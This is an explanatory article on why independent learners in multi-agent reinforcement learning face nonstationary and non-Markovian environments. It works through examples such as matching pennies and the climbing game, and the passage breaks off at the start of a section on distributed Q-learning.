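# Nonstationarity of independent learners in multi-agent reinforcement learning

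## Learning alone in an environment that contains other learners

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, nonstationarity is the problem that an agent's environment keeps changing because other agents are learning too. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot controlled by one) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Its classical guarantees cover a single agent in an environment with fixed rules, but many applications involve several interacting agents. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games*, list chess, Go, robotic manipulation and autonomous driving among these applications, and call the classical framework inadequate for them because it leaves out adaptive agents.

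The simplest way to train several agents is to have each one run an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treat the others as part of its environment. According to *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), practitioners do this even though it violates the algorithms' assumptions, because it scales well and often gives good results.

### One agent: Markov decision processes and Q-learning

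A Markov decision process is the standard model of one agent acting over time. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma \in [0, 1)$, which makes later rewards count for less. The process is Markovian because the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. The standard version is also stationary, meaning that $T$ and $R$ are the same at every time step. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent's task is to find a policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards.

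Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the example of a corridor with left, middle and right cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the right cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The value $V$ of the middle cell satisfies $V = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V$, so $V$ is about 0.98. The value of the left cell is about 0.86.

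That calculation uses the transition probabilities. Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does without them. It keeps a table with one number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, an estimate of the discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes $a$ in $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. After each step, in which the agent takes $a$ in $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, it changes a single entry:

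$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha \left( r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s', b) \right)$$

The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the new evidence. Suppose the corridor table starts at zero and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first successful step out of the middle cell raises the entry for "right" there to 0.5. The next time the agent steps from left to middle, it receives no reward, but the entry for "right" in the left-hand cell still rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$. In this way, information about the reward travels backward through the table.

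Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the entries converge with probability 1 to the true optimal values, written $Q^*$. Their theorem needs the following:

- The environment is a finite Markov decision process with fixed transition and reward probabilities, and the rewards are bounded.
- The agent stores its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for every state and action.
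- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the step sizes shrink, but not too fast: their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite.

A step size of $1/n$ on the $n$th try of an action satisfies the last condition, but a constant step size does not, because the sum of its squares is infinite.

In their proof, Watkins and Dayan imagine writing each step of experience on a card and stacking the cards in order to define an artificial decision process. To take action $a$ in state $s$, a player searches down from the top for a card recording that pair and tosses a coin weighted by that card's step size. Depending on the toss, the player either replays the recorded reward and next state or keeps searching. The Q-learning estimates at any moment are exactly the optimal values of this card game. As the stack grows, the game's probabilities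 and average rewards approach those of the real process, so the estimates approach $Q^*$. This last step requires every card to be a sample from the same $T$ and $R$. The argument can still work if the environment changes once and then stays fixed, because the old cards gradually lose their weight, but if the environment keeps changing, the card game has no fixed process to approach.

### Several agents: stochastic games

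Lloyd Shapley introduced the stochastic game, also called a Markov game, in 1953. It keeps the states, transitions and discount factor of a Markov decision process but has $n$ agents, who all see the state and choose their actions at the same time. Their choices form a joint action $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$. Each agent $i$ has its own reward function $R_i$, and both the transition function and the reward functions depend on the whole joint action. With one agent, the definition reduces to a Markov decision process.

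An agent's reward in such a game depends on what the other agents do, so it has no best policy independent of theirs. A best response is a policy that earns the most reward possible against given policies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that a discounted stochastic game with finitely many states and actions always has at least one equilibrium and may have several. Most multi-agent algorithms aim to reach a Nash equilibrium.

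### Independent learners and joint-action learners

How much an agent can learn about such a game depends on what it observes. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) distinguished independent learners from joint-action learners, a distinction the field still uses. An independent learner records only its own actions and rewards, and learns one value for each action. A joint-action learner also observes what the others did, and learns a value for each combination of actions. In a game where two agents have two actions each, an independent learner keeps two values and a joint-action learner keeps four.

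The joint-action learner controls only its own part of the combination, so to choose an action from the four numbers it also needs an estimate of how the others will act. In Claus and Boutilier's version, it counts how often each of the others has played each action, treats those frequencies as probabilities, and uses them as weights to average its joint values.

Claus and Boutilier studied repeated games with a single state. For games with many states, *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021) uses the usual convention that independent learners and joint-action learners both observe the state and their own reward, but only joint-action learners observe the full joint action. Control theorists call independent learners "payoff-based", and game theorists call them "radically uncoupled".

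People use independent learners, which observe less, partly because existing single-agent algorithms work without modification. Often there is also no alternative. Yongacoglu and colleagues point out that rivals may want to hide their actions, and that even willing partners may be unable to communicate or store so much information. In one of the settings that Ozdaglar and colleagues study, an agent may not know that it has an opponent at all. Claus and Boutilier considered independent learning appropriate for such an agent, and for one that cannot identify the others' actions or has no reason to think they are acting strategically.

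The remaining reason to use independent learners is the size of the joint action space. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2025) give the example of three robots with six actions each, which have $6^3 = 216$ joint actions. With ten such robots, a joint-action learner would need values for more than 60 million joint actions in every state, while an independent learner would still need values only for its own six actions.

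### The environment that one agent faces

An independent learner never sees the other agents' actions, but those actions still affect its rewards and the next state. To the learner, they are a source of randomness, and the transition probabilities and expected rewards it faces are averages over them.

Take agent $i$ in state $s$, choosing action $a_i$. Write $a_{-i}$ for the actions of all the other agents. Each of them draws its action independently from its own policy, so the probability of a particular combination is the product of the individual probabilities:

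$$\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s) = \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

The chance that agent $i$ ends up in $s'$ is the chance under each combination, weighted by how likely that combination is:

$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

The same weighting gives its expected reward:

$$\bar{R}_i(s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})\, R_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}, s')$$

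These two functions make up agent $i$'s local environment. In the corridor example, suppose that steps to the right fail because a second robot blocks the way 20% of the time, not because the floor is slippery. An agent that cannot see the second robot experiences exactly the same corridor as before, with a success probability of 0.8. If the second robot starts blocking 60% of the time, the success probability falls to 0.4 and the value of the middle cell falls from 0.98 to about 0.87, even though the underlying game has not changed.

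If the other agents are frozen, meaning each keeps one policy that depends only on the current state, then $T_i$ and $\bar{R}_i$ do not change over time, and the local environment is an ordinary Markov decision process. Yongacoglu and colleagues and Garrido-Merchán both state that the optimal policy of this process is a best response to the other agents. The Watkins–Dayan theorem also applies to it, so if agent $i$ keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its step sizes as required, Q-learning will converge to the values of a best response without ever observing another agent's action. Some best response to frozen agents always depends only on the current state, so agent $i$ loses nothing by considering only such policies.

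If the other agents are learning, $\pi_{-i}$ changes over time, which changes $T_i$ and $\bar{R}_i$ too. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that each agent's local transition function is non-stationary even when the underlying environment is stationary. (If the others' choices also depend on past events that agent $i$ cannot see, its local environment may not be Markovian either.) Garrido-Merchán concludes that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct when they are frozen but incorrect when everyone is learning. Claus and Boutilier agree that convergence is no longer guaranteed, but add that plain Q-learning can succeed if every agent's strategy eventually settles. The two positions are compatible because nothing in the theorem implies that the strategies will settle. Whether they do depends on the game and on how the agents learn.

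### An example: matching pennies

Matching pennies is about the smallest game in which the difficulty appears. Two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. If the coins match, the first player (the matcher) wins 1 and the second (the mismatcher) loses 1. If they differ, the payoffs are reversed. The game has only one state, and for a learner that considers one round at a time, the value of an action is its expected reward. So the Q-learning update reduces to $Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a))$, the form that Claus and Boutilier used.

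Let the matcher be an independent learner, and let the mismatcher show heads with probability $q$. If the matcher shows heads, it wins 1 with probability $q$ and loses 1 otherwise, so its expected payoff is $q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$. Its expected payoff from tails is $1 - 2q$.

| Mismatcher shows heads | Value of heads to the matcher | Value of tails to the matcher | Matcher's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
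| 80% of the time | +0.6 | −0.6 | always heads |
| 30% of the time | −0.4 | +0.4 | always tails |
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | anything |

Against a fixed opponent that shows heads 80% of the time, the matcher's estimates converge to 0.6 for heads and −0.6 for tails, so it learns to play heads. But a mismatcher that is also learning now loses 0.6 a round on average, and it can do better by showing heads less often. Once it shows heads only 30% of the time, heads is worth −0.4 to the matcher, and always playing heads has gone from the best policy to the worst. The only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time, which gives each an average of zero.

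The matcher will also be slow to respond to the change, partly because of the step sizes that the theorem requires. Suppose it tried each side 1,000 times while the opponent played heads 80% of the time, using a step size of $1/n$, which makes each estimate the average of all rewards from that side. After the opponent moves to 30%, it takes about 1,500 new results from heads, averaging −0.4, to cancel the 1,000 old ones averaging +0.6. Until then the matcher still ranks heads above tails. With a constant step size of 0.1, the expected estimates would change order after nine more tries of each side. But the estimates would keep fluctuating even if the opponent stopped changing, which is why the theorem excludes constant step sizes.

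Part of this problem is easier for a joint-action learner, because its value for "both show heads" is +1 whatever the opponent's policy. But its estimate of how often the opponent shows heads still goes out of date, because the estimate is based on past play and the opponent is still adapting.

Researchers often call this the moving target problem. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) distinguishes it from the non-stationarity of single-agent learning, where the environment itself causes the change. In matching pennies, the matcher's success gave the mismatcher a reason to change its play, whereas gears wear and weather shifts whether or not the learner succeeds.

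What can still be proved about agents that all learn at once? How much of the problem do the standard remedies, such as training with access to every agent's actions, solve? Is it another form of a problem game theorists already know, in which an agent's beliefs assign zero probability to the kind of learner it faces?

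## Which assumption breaks: stationarity or the Markov property

The convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes that the environment is stationary and Markovian. Co-learners (other agents whose policies also change as they learn) make the environment nonstationary, and the problem is commonly named after this effect alone. But they usually break the Markov property too, which is harder to repair.

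### Two separate properties

Let $h_t = (s_0, a_0, r_0, \ldots, s_t)$ be an agent's history at time $t$: the states it has seen, the actions it took and the rewards it received. The environment is Markovian if the current state makes the rest of the history irrelevant. Formally, at each time $t$ there is a function $P_t$ such that, for every history ending in $s_t$,

$$\Pr(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid h_t, a_t) = P_t(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$$

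The subscript on $P_t$ allows the probabilities to change with the clock. A Markovian environment is stationary if $P_t$ is the same function at every time step. An environment that is not Markovian can also follow an unchanging rule, as long as the rule takes some of the history as an input. Neither property implies the other, as four versions of the corridor from the previous section show:

| Chance that a step to the right succeeds | Stationary? | Markovian? |
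|---|---|---|
| Always 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.8 for the first 1,000 steps, then 0.4 | No | Yes |
| 0.8, or 0.4 if the agent also tried to go right the time before | Yes | No |
| As in the row above, but with both chances shrinking over time | No | No |

The word "nonstationary" also means different things in probability theory and in research on bandits, which are problems where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, as *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) points out. In probability theory, a process is stationary if the joint distribution of any set of its values stays the same when they are all shifted equally in time. Bandit researchers call a problem nonstationary if a hidden state that affects the rewards can change. An opponent that switches randomly between two habits, with the same chance of switching in every round, can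 be stationary under the first definition and nonstationary under the second.

### Two histories, one state

Suppose the mismatcher in matching pennies, which wins when the coins differ, is a Q-learner with a step size of 0.5, and its estimates for heads and tails both start at zero. It shows the side with the higher estimate 90% of the time, and chooses at random when the estimates are equal. In the first round it happens to show heads. What it does next depends on what the matcher showed:

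- If the matcher showed heads, the coins matched and the mismatcher lost 1. Its estimate for heads falls to −0.5, so in the second round it shows heads 10% of the time.
- If the matcher showed tails, the coins differed and the mismatcher won 1. Its estimate for heads rises to 0.5, so in the second round it shows heads 90% of the time.

Showing heads in the second round is worth −0.8 to the matcher after the first history and +0.8 after the second. The game has only one state and both histories are one round long, so no function of the state, the action and the time can give both values. The matcher's environment is therefore not Markovian.

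The difference comes entirely from the matcher's own earlier action. Whether the mismatcher starts with heads or tails, in the second round it shows the opposite of the matcher's first choice 90% of the time. A matcher that switches sides therefore expects to win 0.8 in the second round, while one that shows heads with the same probability in both rounds expects at most zero. There is always a best response to frozen opponents that depends only on the current state, but no best response to this learner does.

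### The theorem

Laurent, Matignon and Le Fort-Piat (2011), in *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian*, gave formal conditions under which learning agents have this effect. Their argument for two agents, $i$ and $j$, is as follows.

1. A learner is a function from its history to a policy. Write $L_j(h)$ for the policy that agent $j$ has after history $h$. For a frozen agent, this function is constant.
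2. Agent $j$ has divergent learning paths if two histories $h$ and $h'$ of the same length end in the same state $s$ but leave $j$ with different policies there.
3. The effects of $j$'s actions are observable to $i$ if, for some action $a_i$, the difference between those two policies changes the probabilities of $i$'s next state or reward.
4. If both conditions hold, $i$ faces different probabilities after $h$ and $h'$, although the state, its action and the time are all the same. So no function $P_t$ can describe $i$'s local environment, and that environment is not Markovian.

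The argument also requires that $i$'s own record differ between the two histories. If $h$ and $h'$ look identical to $i$, it experiences only the average of what follows them. Matching pennies meets this requirement because a player can work out the other's move from its own move and reward.

Laurent and colleagues illustrate the concepts with a Q-learning case study and argue that these concepts help explain both the successes and the failures of existing algorithms. A success is easier to understand when one of the conditions does not hold. For example, a co-learner that trains only on old recordings changes its policy over time, but $i$'s actions do not affect the change. Its learning paths therefore do not diverge, so $i$'s environment is nonstationary but still Markovian. The observability condition fails if $j$ only shifts between two actions with the same consequences for $i$.

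Effects on rewards have to count as observable too. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) studies games in which each player's next state depends only on its own state and action, while its reward may depend on everyone's. This fits businesses that run their own equipment but sell at a common price. A player's transitions are then stationary and Markovian no matter how the others learn, and the player can estimate them from its own experience. But its rewards can still depend on history. Matching pennies is an extreme case because it has only one state.

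An agent that accounts for this dependence can get more reward. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, tested their algorithm, FURTHER, in a game where two players want to choose the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Its opponent was a Q-learner whose starting values favored Stravinsky. FURTHER kept choosing Bach and received no reward until the Q-learner's value for Stravinsky fell below its value for Bach. After that, FURTHER received the maximum reward of 2 per round. A comparison algorithm that assumed the opponent's policy would stay fixed received less.

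### Noise, drift, adversaries and hidden information

Four other difficulties are easy to confuse with co-learning.

The first is random noise. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat) lists stochasticity and nonstationarity as separate obstacles to coordination. Noise with a fixed distribution does not prevent Q-learning from converging, because more data averages it out. When a co-learner changes, old data becomes misleading, and collecting more of it does not help. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) notes that basic reinforcement learning methods nevertheless treat these changes as random fluctuations, which can hide a strong pattern. If the matcher in the example chose its first move at random and then looked only at its average winnings in the second round, heads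 and tails would both appear to be worth zero. The mismatcher would seem to be tossing a fair coin, when it was responding to the matcher's last move.

Drift is change that comes from outside. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) classifies nonstationarity by its cause: passive if the change is independent of the agent's actions, active if it depends on them, and hybrid if both occur. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, give the example of a robot that can do a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors and lowers all later rewards. If each run lowers them by 10%, the total reward over ten days is about 65 for running and 80 for walking. Running still gives a higher reward than walking on any single day, so a method that assumes the decline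 has outside causes will keep choosing to run, which damages the motors further.

The robot has no co-learner, so dependence on an agent's own past actions also occurs in single-agent learning. But a co-learner, unlike a motor, changes in response to its own rewards. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, use the term "endogenous non-stationarity" for cases where deploying a policy causes other agents to adapt, which changes the transitions or rewards. They argue that the harder a system exploits past patterns, the faster others adapt and make those patterns obsolete. This argument fits matching pennies, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but not agents with the same interests, who may adapt in ways that strengthen the pattern.

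Whether another agent is an adversary is a separate question from whether it learns. In the standard adversarial bandit problem that Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe, an adversary fixes all the rewards before the first round. The rewards then depend only on the action and the time, so the environment is Markovian. If the adversary adapts during play, the survey notes that the usual measure of regret, which compares the agent's rewards with those of a better choice in hindsight, is no longer adequate. A similar distinction applies to adversaries that falsify the states an agent observes. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) states that most models of such attacks assume an adversary without memory. Conversely, a teammate with the same rewards as the agent can satisfy both conditions of the theorem.

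Theorists sometimes model an arbitrary opponent as a sequence of changing Markov decision processes, an approach that *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) discusses. The sequence accurately describes what the agent faced in one run, but it leaves out the fact that a learning opponent would have produced a different sequence if the agent had acted differently.

Hidden information is the closest of the four to co-learning. An environment is partially observable if the agent cannot see everything in the state that affects what happens next. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on hidden information with and without co-learning. In their game, four agents each choose an action and predict the others' actions, and all share a reward for accurate predictions. Each agent normally sees what its two neighbors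 did in the previous step.

When all four learned together, agents that could see scored 9.6 to 10.0, and "blind" agents, which received no observations, still scored 8.9 to 9.2. The agents had settled on simple conventions about what to play, so they hardly needed observations. Replacing two of the trained agents with agents that followed fixed policies lowered scores to 4.0 to 4.8.

Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside two fixed partners that repeated cycles of actions, starting each episode at a random point. The partners did not learn, but their position in the cycle was hidden. Agents with memory learned to infer it, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. Hidden information can therefore make a task hard even when the partners are not learning, while training agents together can simplify a task enough for blind agents to solve it.

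The two difficulties overlap. *Forager* (2026) classifies nonstationary rewards as a form of partial observability, because the agent cannot see the process that changes them. With a co-learner, the agent cannot see the contents of the other learner's memory.

### Adding the learners' memory to the state

If that memory is the missing information, including it in the state should restore both properties. Let $m_j$ be everything stored in agent $j$ that affects its actions or its learning, such as its table of estimates, its step sizes and any saved experience. Let $U_j$ be its update rule, which gives the probability of each new memory $m_j'$ after an experience $\tau_j$ (the state, $j$'s action and reward, and the next state). With two agents and rewards fixed by the joint action, the probabilities that agent $i$ faces are

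$$\Pr(s', m_j' \mid s, m_j, a_i) = \sum_{a_j} \pi_j(a_j \mid s, m_j)\; T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j)\; U_j(m_j' \mid m_j, \tau_j)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the time or on earlier history, so agent $i$ faces a stationary Markov decision process with a larger state. In the matching pennies example, the single state becomes one state for each pair of estimates the mismatcher might hold. When the estimates are −0.5 for heads and 0 for tails, showing heads earns the matcher −0.8 on average, regardless of the round or how the mismatcher arrived at those estimates.

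Several research groups have built on this idea. Kim and colleagues define an "active Markov game", which adds the agents' policy parameters and update rules to an ordinary stochastic game. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, define a "meta-game" in which each step is a whole episode of the original game, the state is all the agents' policy parameters, and an action chooses a policy for the next episode. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) treats the other players' parameters as part of a hidden state and their updates as part of the environment's dynamics, which leaves a standard single-agent problem.

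Nonstationarity therefore depends on how the agent describes its situation. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar point, using multi-agent learning as an example of an environment that can be viewed as either nonstationary or partially observable. It also shows that adding time to the state makes any nonstationary Markov decision process stationary. This accounts for drift on a fixed schedule, but not for a co-learner. In the matching pennies example, both histories end at the same time, but the matcher faces different probabilities after each.

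#### Are the current parameters enough?

If the matcher could see the mismatcher's current estimates, it would know the mismatcher's action probabilities for the next round, but not necessarily for the round after. Suppose two mismatchers have the same estimates, 0.5 for heads and 0 for tails, but one has a step size of 0.5 and the other 0.1. Both show heads 90% of the time. If each shows heads and loses, the estimate for heads falls to −0.25 in the first and to 0.35 in the second, so the first will now show heads 10% of the time and the second still 90%.

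To plan ahead, the matcher needs to account for the update rule as well as the parameters, but it does not have to know the rule in advance. If it always faces the same mismatcher, the rule is a fixed part of the environment, and the matcher can learn its effects from experience, as it would with any other unknown transition function. Lu and colleagues' algorithm, M-FOS, works this way. An earlier method, LOLA, needs access to the opponent's learning algorithm because it calculates how its own choices will change the opponent's next update. If the matcher meets different mismatchers with different rules, the rule becomes a hidden part of the state. Kim and colleagues assume that an agent cannot see the others' parameters or update rules, so FURTHER is designed to infer both from the others' actions.

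A learner's parameters may also be only part of its memory. Suppose two mismatchers both use a step size of $1/n$ on the $n$th try of each side, and both have estimates of 0.5 for heads and 0.3 for tails. One has tried heads 4 times and the other 400 times. If each now shows heads and loses, the first mismatcher's estimate for heads falls to 0.2, below its estimate for tails, while the second's stays just under 0.5. They started with the same rule and estimates, so the difference comes from the number of past tries. Lu and colleagues' matrix-game experiments avoid this problem because every opponent updates using only the current state of the meta-game.

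#### What the larger state costs

The Q-learning convergence theorem usually still does not apply when the state includes the learners' memory, because it requires a finite number of states, with every action tried infinitely often in each. A learner's memory can take infinitely many values, and some parts of it, such as a count of past tries, never return to an earlier value.

Chandak and colleagues raise a related objection to treating a changing environment as one large process. The usual methods for such a process assume that the agent can always return to every state, but a health service, for example, cannot return to past years. Chandak and colleagues make a weaker assumption, "higher-order stationarity", under which a policy's performance may change over time but the way it changes is fixed.

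Dividing each value into a limited number of levels makes the state space finite, but it is still enormous. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Wan and colleagues, 2024) does this for a version of M-FOS whose state contains every agent's Q-table. Its bound on the experience M-FOS needs grows exponentially with the number of states and actions in the original game and with the number of agents. In matching pennies, two Q-learners have four estimates between them, and 20 levels for each estimate give 160,000 combinations. In a game with ten states and two actions per player, they have 40 estimates and more than $10^{52}$ combinations.

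The opponent's update rule must also stay fixed, but it may not if the opponent uses the same method. When two M-FOS agents play each other, each learns to influence a learner that is itself changing how it learns. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this is independent learning again, one level up, and that it is unstable and depends heavily on the starting point. To reduce the problem, they first train each agent against ordinary learners that treat their opponents as fixed, then gradually replace those learners with other M-FOS agents.

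## Failures to coordinate when agents share one reward

Agents that all receive the same reward have no reason to work against each other, but independent learners still often settle on a joint policy that earns less than the best one available. Nonstationarity, the usual explanation, accounts for only part of the problem. In the best-known example, two agents reach the same inferior outcome even if they take turns learning, so that each learns while the other's policy is fixed.

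### Hunters on a grid

Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents*, compared independent Q-learners with learners that shared information. The agents were hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a 10-by-10 grid. A hunter could see prey only within a limited distance, and its state was the relative position of the nearest prey. Each hunter received a reward for a capture and a penalty for every other move. Tan counted the steps in each trial, which ended with the first capture.

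When one hunter could catch a prey alone, pairs of hunters learned faster if they updated a single common policy, averaged their policies from time to time, or replayed each other's successful hunts, but independent hunters eventually performed just as well. In the same task, hunters that shared where they saw prey eventually caught it in fewer steps than independent hunters, provided they could see far enough.

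Independent hunters had more trouble when a capture required two hunters in or next to the prey's cell. With two prey on the grid, each independent hunter learned to head straight for a prey. The hunters made a capture if both happened to chase the same prey and failed otherwise. Over 10,000 trials their performance kept fluctuating and never reached that of hunters that could also see their partner's position. Those hunters learned more slowly at first because adding the partner's position greatly increased the number of states. Hunters that also told each other what they saw learned even more slowly at first but performed best in the end.

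Amato (2024), in *(A Partial Survey of) Decentralized, Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cites Tan when noting that independent Q-learning may fail to converge because the other agents are also learning. But Tan varied what the hunters could observe, not whether their partners were learning. Hunters that could see their partner had more information, but they still learned values only for their own actions, and their partner's policy changed as much as before. A hunter that cannot tell whether its partner is nearby would have the same handicap if the partner's policy were fixed.

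Tan found that sharing sightings slowed training when the hunters could see only a short distance, because one hunter could not stay with a prey long enough for the other to catch up. In *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, a 2026 study of predators and prey on a grid, the agents' speed and stamina determined whether centralized or decentralized learning worked better.

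### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier introduced the climbing game, which has only one state. Two agents each choose a, b or c at the same time, and both receive the payoff in the corresponding cell. The only thing an agent cannot see is the other's choice. The last row and column show each action's average payoff against a partner that picks all three actions equally often.

| | Column agent: a | Column agent: b | Column agent: c | Row agent's average |
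|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent: a | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| Row agent: b | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| Row agent: c | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Column agent's average | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

The best outcome is for both agents to play a. At the start of training, however, both explore almost at random, so the row agent's estimate for a moves toward $(11 - 30 + 0)/3 = -6.33$, while its estimate for c moves toward 1.67. The column agent's estimates also favor c, so both agents start to choose c. If each agent divided the rest of its play equally between b and c, a would be the row agent's best action only if the column agent played a more than 61% of the time, and the column agent's best action only if the row agent played a more than 65% of the time.

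A joint-action learner has the same difficulty. It can learn that both agents playing a earns a reward of 11, but it weights that reward by how often its partner has played a. If the partner has chosen at random, the weighted average for a is again −6.33. Claus and Boutilier concluded that joint-action learners performed much like independent learners despite having more information.

The agents leave c because the row agent can earn 6 instead of 5 by switching to b. In the 2,500-round experiment that Claus and Boutilier plotted, the agents first settled on c together. The row agent then moved to b, and the column agent followed, which raised the payoff to 7. Both agents then stayed at b.

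Each move happens only once the partner is exploring very little. Suppose the column agent plays c with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and divides the rest equally between a and b. The row agent's expected payoff is then $6 - 17.5\varepsilon$ from b and $5 - 5\varepsilon$ from c, so b is better only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.08. By the same calculation, the column agent will follow only once the row agent is exploring less than about 5.4% of the time. But as exploration fades, the agents try alternatives less often, and their shrinking step sizes make old estimates harder to overturn. Claus and Boutilier warn that in complicated games these delays could make eventual convergence of little practical use.

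Once both agents play b, neither can get the reward of 11 by switching to a alone, since that yields −30. Action a becomes the row agent's best choice only if the column agent plays a instead of b at least 73% of the time. Claus and Boutilier argued that both kinds of learner will reach some equilibrium if exploration decreases suitably, though not necessarily the best one.

Claus and Boutilier also studied a penalty game, in which the agents receive 10 if both play a or both play c, and 2 if both play b. If one plays a and the other plays c, they receive a penalty $k$, and all other combinations give 0. Against a partner who chooses uniformly at random, the expected reward is $(10 + k)/3$ for a and 2/3 for b, so b is better than a when $k$ is below −8. With a penalty of −100, Claus and Boutilier considered it virtually certain that the agents would converge on b and receive only 2.

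Matignon and colleagues later used the same penalty, but their ordinary Q-learners found one of the best joint actions in 97% of trials. The agents used a step size of 0.9, which almost replaces each estimate with the latest reward, and a carefully tuned schedule for reducing exploration. Other schedules gave success rates from zero to 85%, so the payoffs alone do not determine whether independent learners coordinate. In the climbing game, though, even tuned Q-learners succeeded in only 16% of trials.

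### Five difficulties

The survey by Matignon and colleagues identifies five reasons why independent learners with a shared reward may fail to coordinate:

- Pareto-selection: there are at least two best joint policies, and mixing them lowers the reward. In the penalty game, this happens when one agent aims for "both a" and the other for "both c".
- Nonstationarity: the other agents' policies change, so each agent's local environment changes too.
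- Stochasticity: the game itself has random rewards or transitions, and an agent cannot tell whether a poor result came from chance or from a partner.
- Alter-exploration: one agent's exploratory moves disturb the others' learning. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that at least one does so is $1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 19% with two agents and 65% with ten.
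- Shadowed equilibria: another joint policy shadows an equilibrium if one agent's departure from the equilibrium can pay less than any single agent's departure from the other policy. In the climbing game, departing from "both a" can pay −30, while departing from "both c" never pays less than 0. "Both c" therefore shadows "both a".

Freezing the partner's policy removes nonstationarity by definition. It also removes the Pareto-selection problem, because the partner has already chosen and the learner only has to respond. Random rewards remain, as does any exploration in the partner's frozen policy, but this noise now has a fixed distribution, so Q-learning can average it out.

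Shadowing persists in full when the column agent's policy is fixed at choosing all three actions equally often. The row agent's Q-learning then converges to the correct values, and c is the best response. An agent can therefore abandon the action that leads to a reward of 11 even when its environment is stationary.

A partner frozen at a would of course teach the learner to play a, so the result of this test depends on which policy is frozen. Taking turns avoids this problem. Amato notes that if one agent at a time finds a best response while the others keep their policies fixed, the group reaches a local optimum (a joint policy that no agent can improve alone). In the climbing game, if the column agent starts out choosing at random, the turns go as follows:

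1. The row agent's best response is c.
2. The column agent's best response to c is also c, for a payoff of 5.
3. The row agent switches to b, for a payoff of 6.
4. The column agent switches to b, for a payoff of 7, and neither agent can improve further.

Claus and Boutilier's agents followed this path to the same result. They ended up with 7 instead of 11 because each agent first judged its actions by how well they worked with a partner that had not yet learned anything. Learning at the same time can explain only why they took so long.

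Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call this "relative overgeneralization" and note that it requires at least three actions per agent. When each agent has only two, a mismatch that makes the better action look worse to one agent makes it look better to the other.

This can still reasonably be called a problem of nonstationarity. The partner chooses at random only because it has just started learning, and a learner that expected it to improve would give less weight to early losses. On this view, the mistake is treating a temporary policy as permanent. Turn-taking does not correct this mistake, because each agent still responds to its partner's current policy without considering what the partner could learn to do. Several algorithms try to correct it without letting the agents observe each other's actions.

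### Repairs that keep the agents independent

These algorithms are optimistic because they assume that a low reward may result from a partner's mistake, which the partner will eventually stop making. This assumption is sensible for a teammate with the same reward, but not for an opponent.

#### Distributed Q-learning

Lauer and Riedmiller introduced distributed Q-learning in 2000. It keeps the highest value that each action has ever produced:

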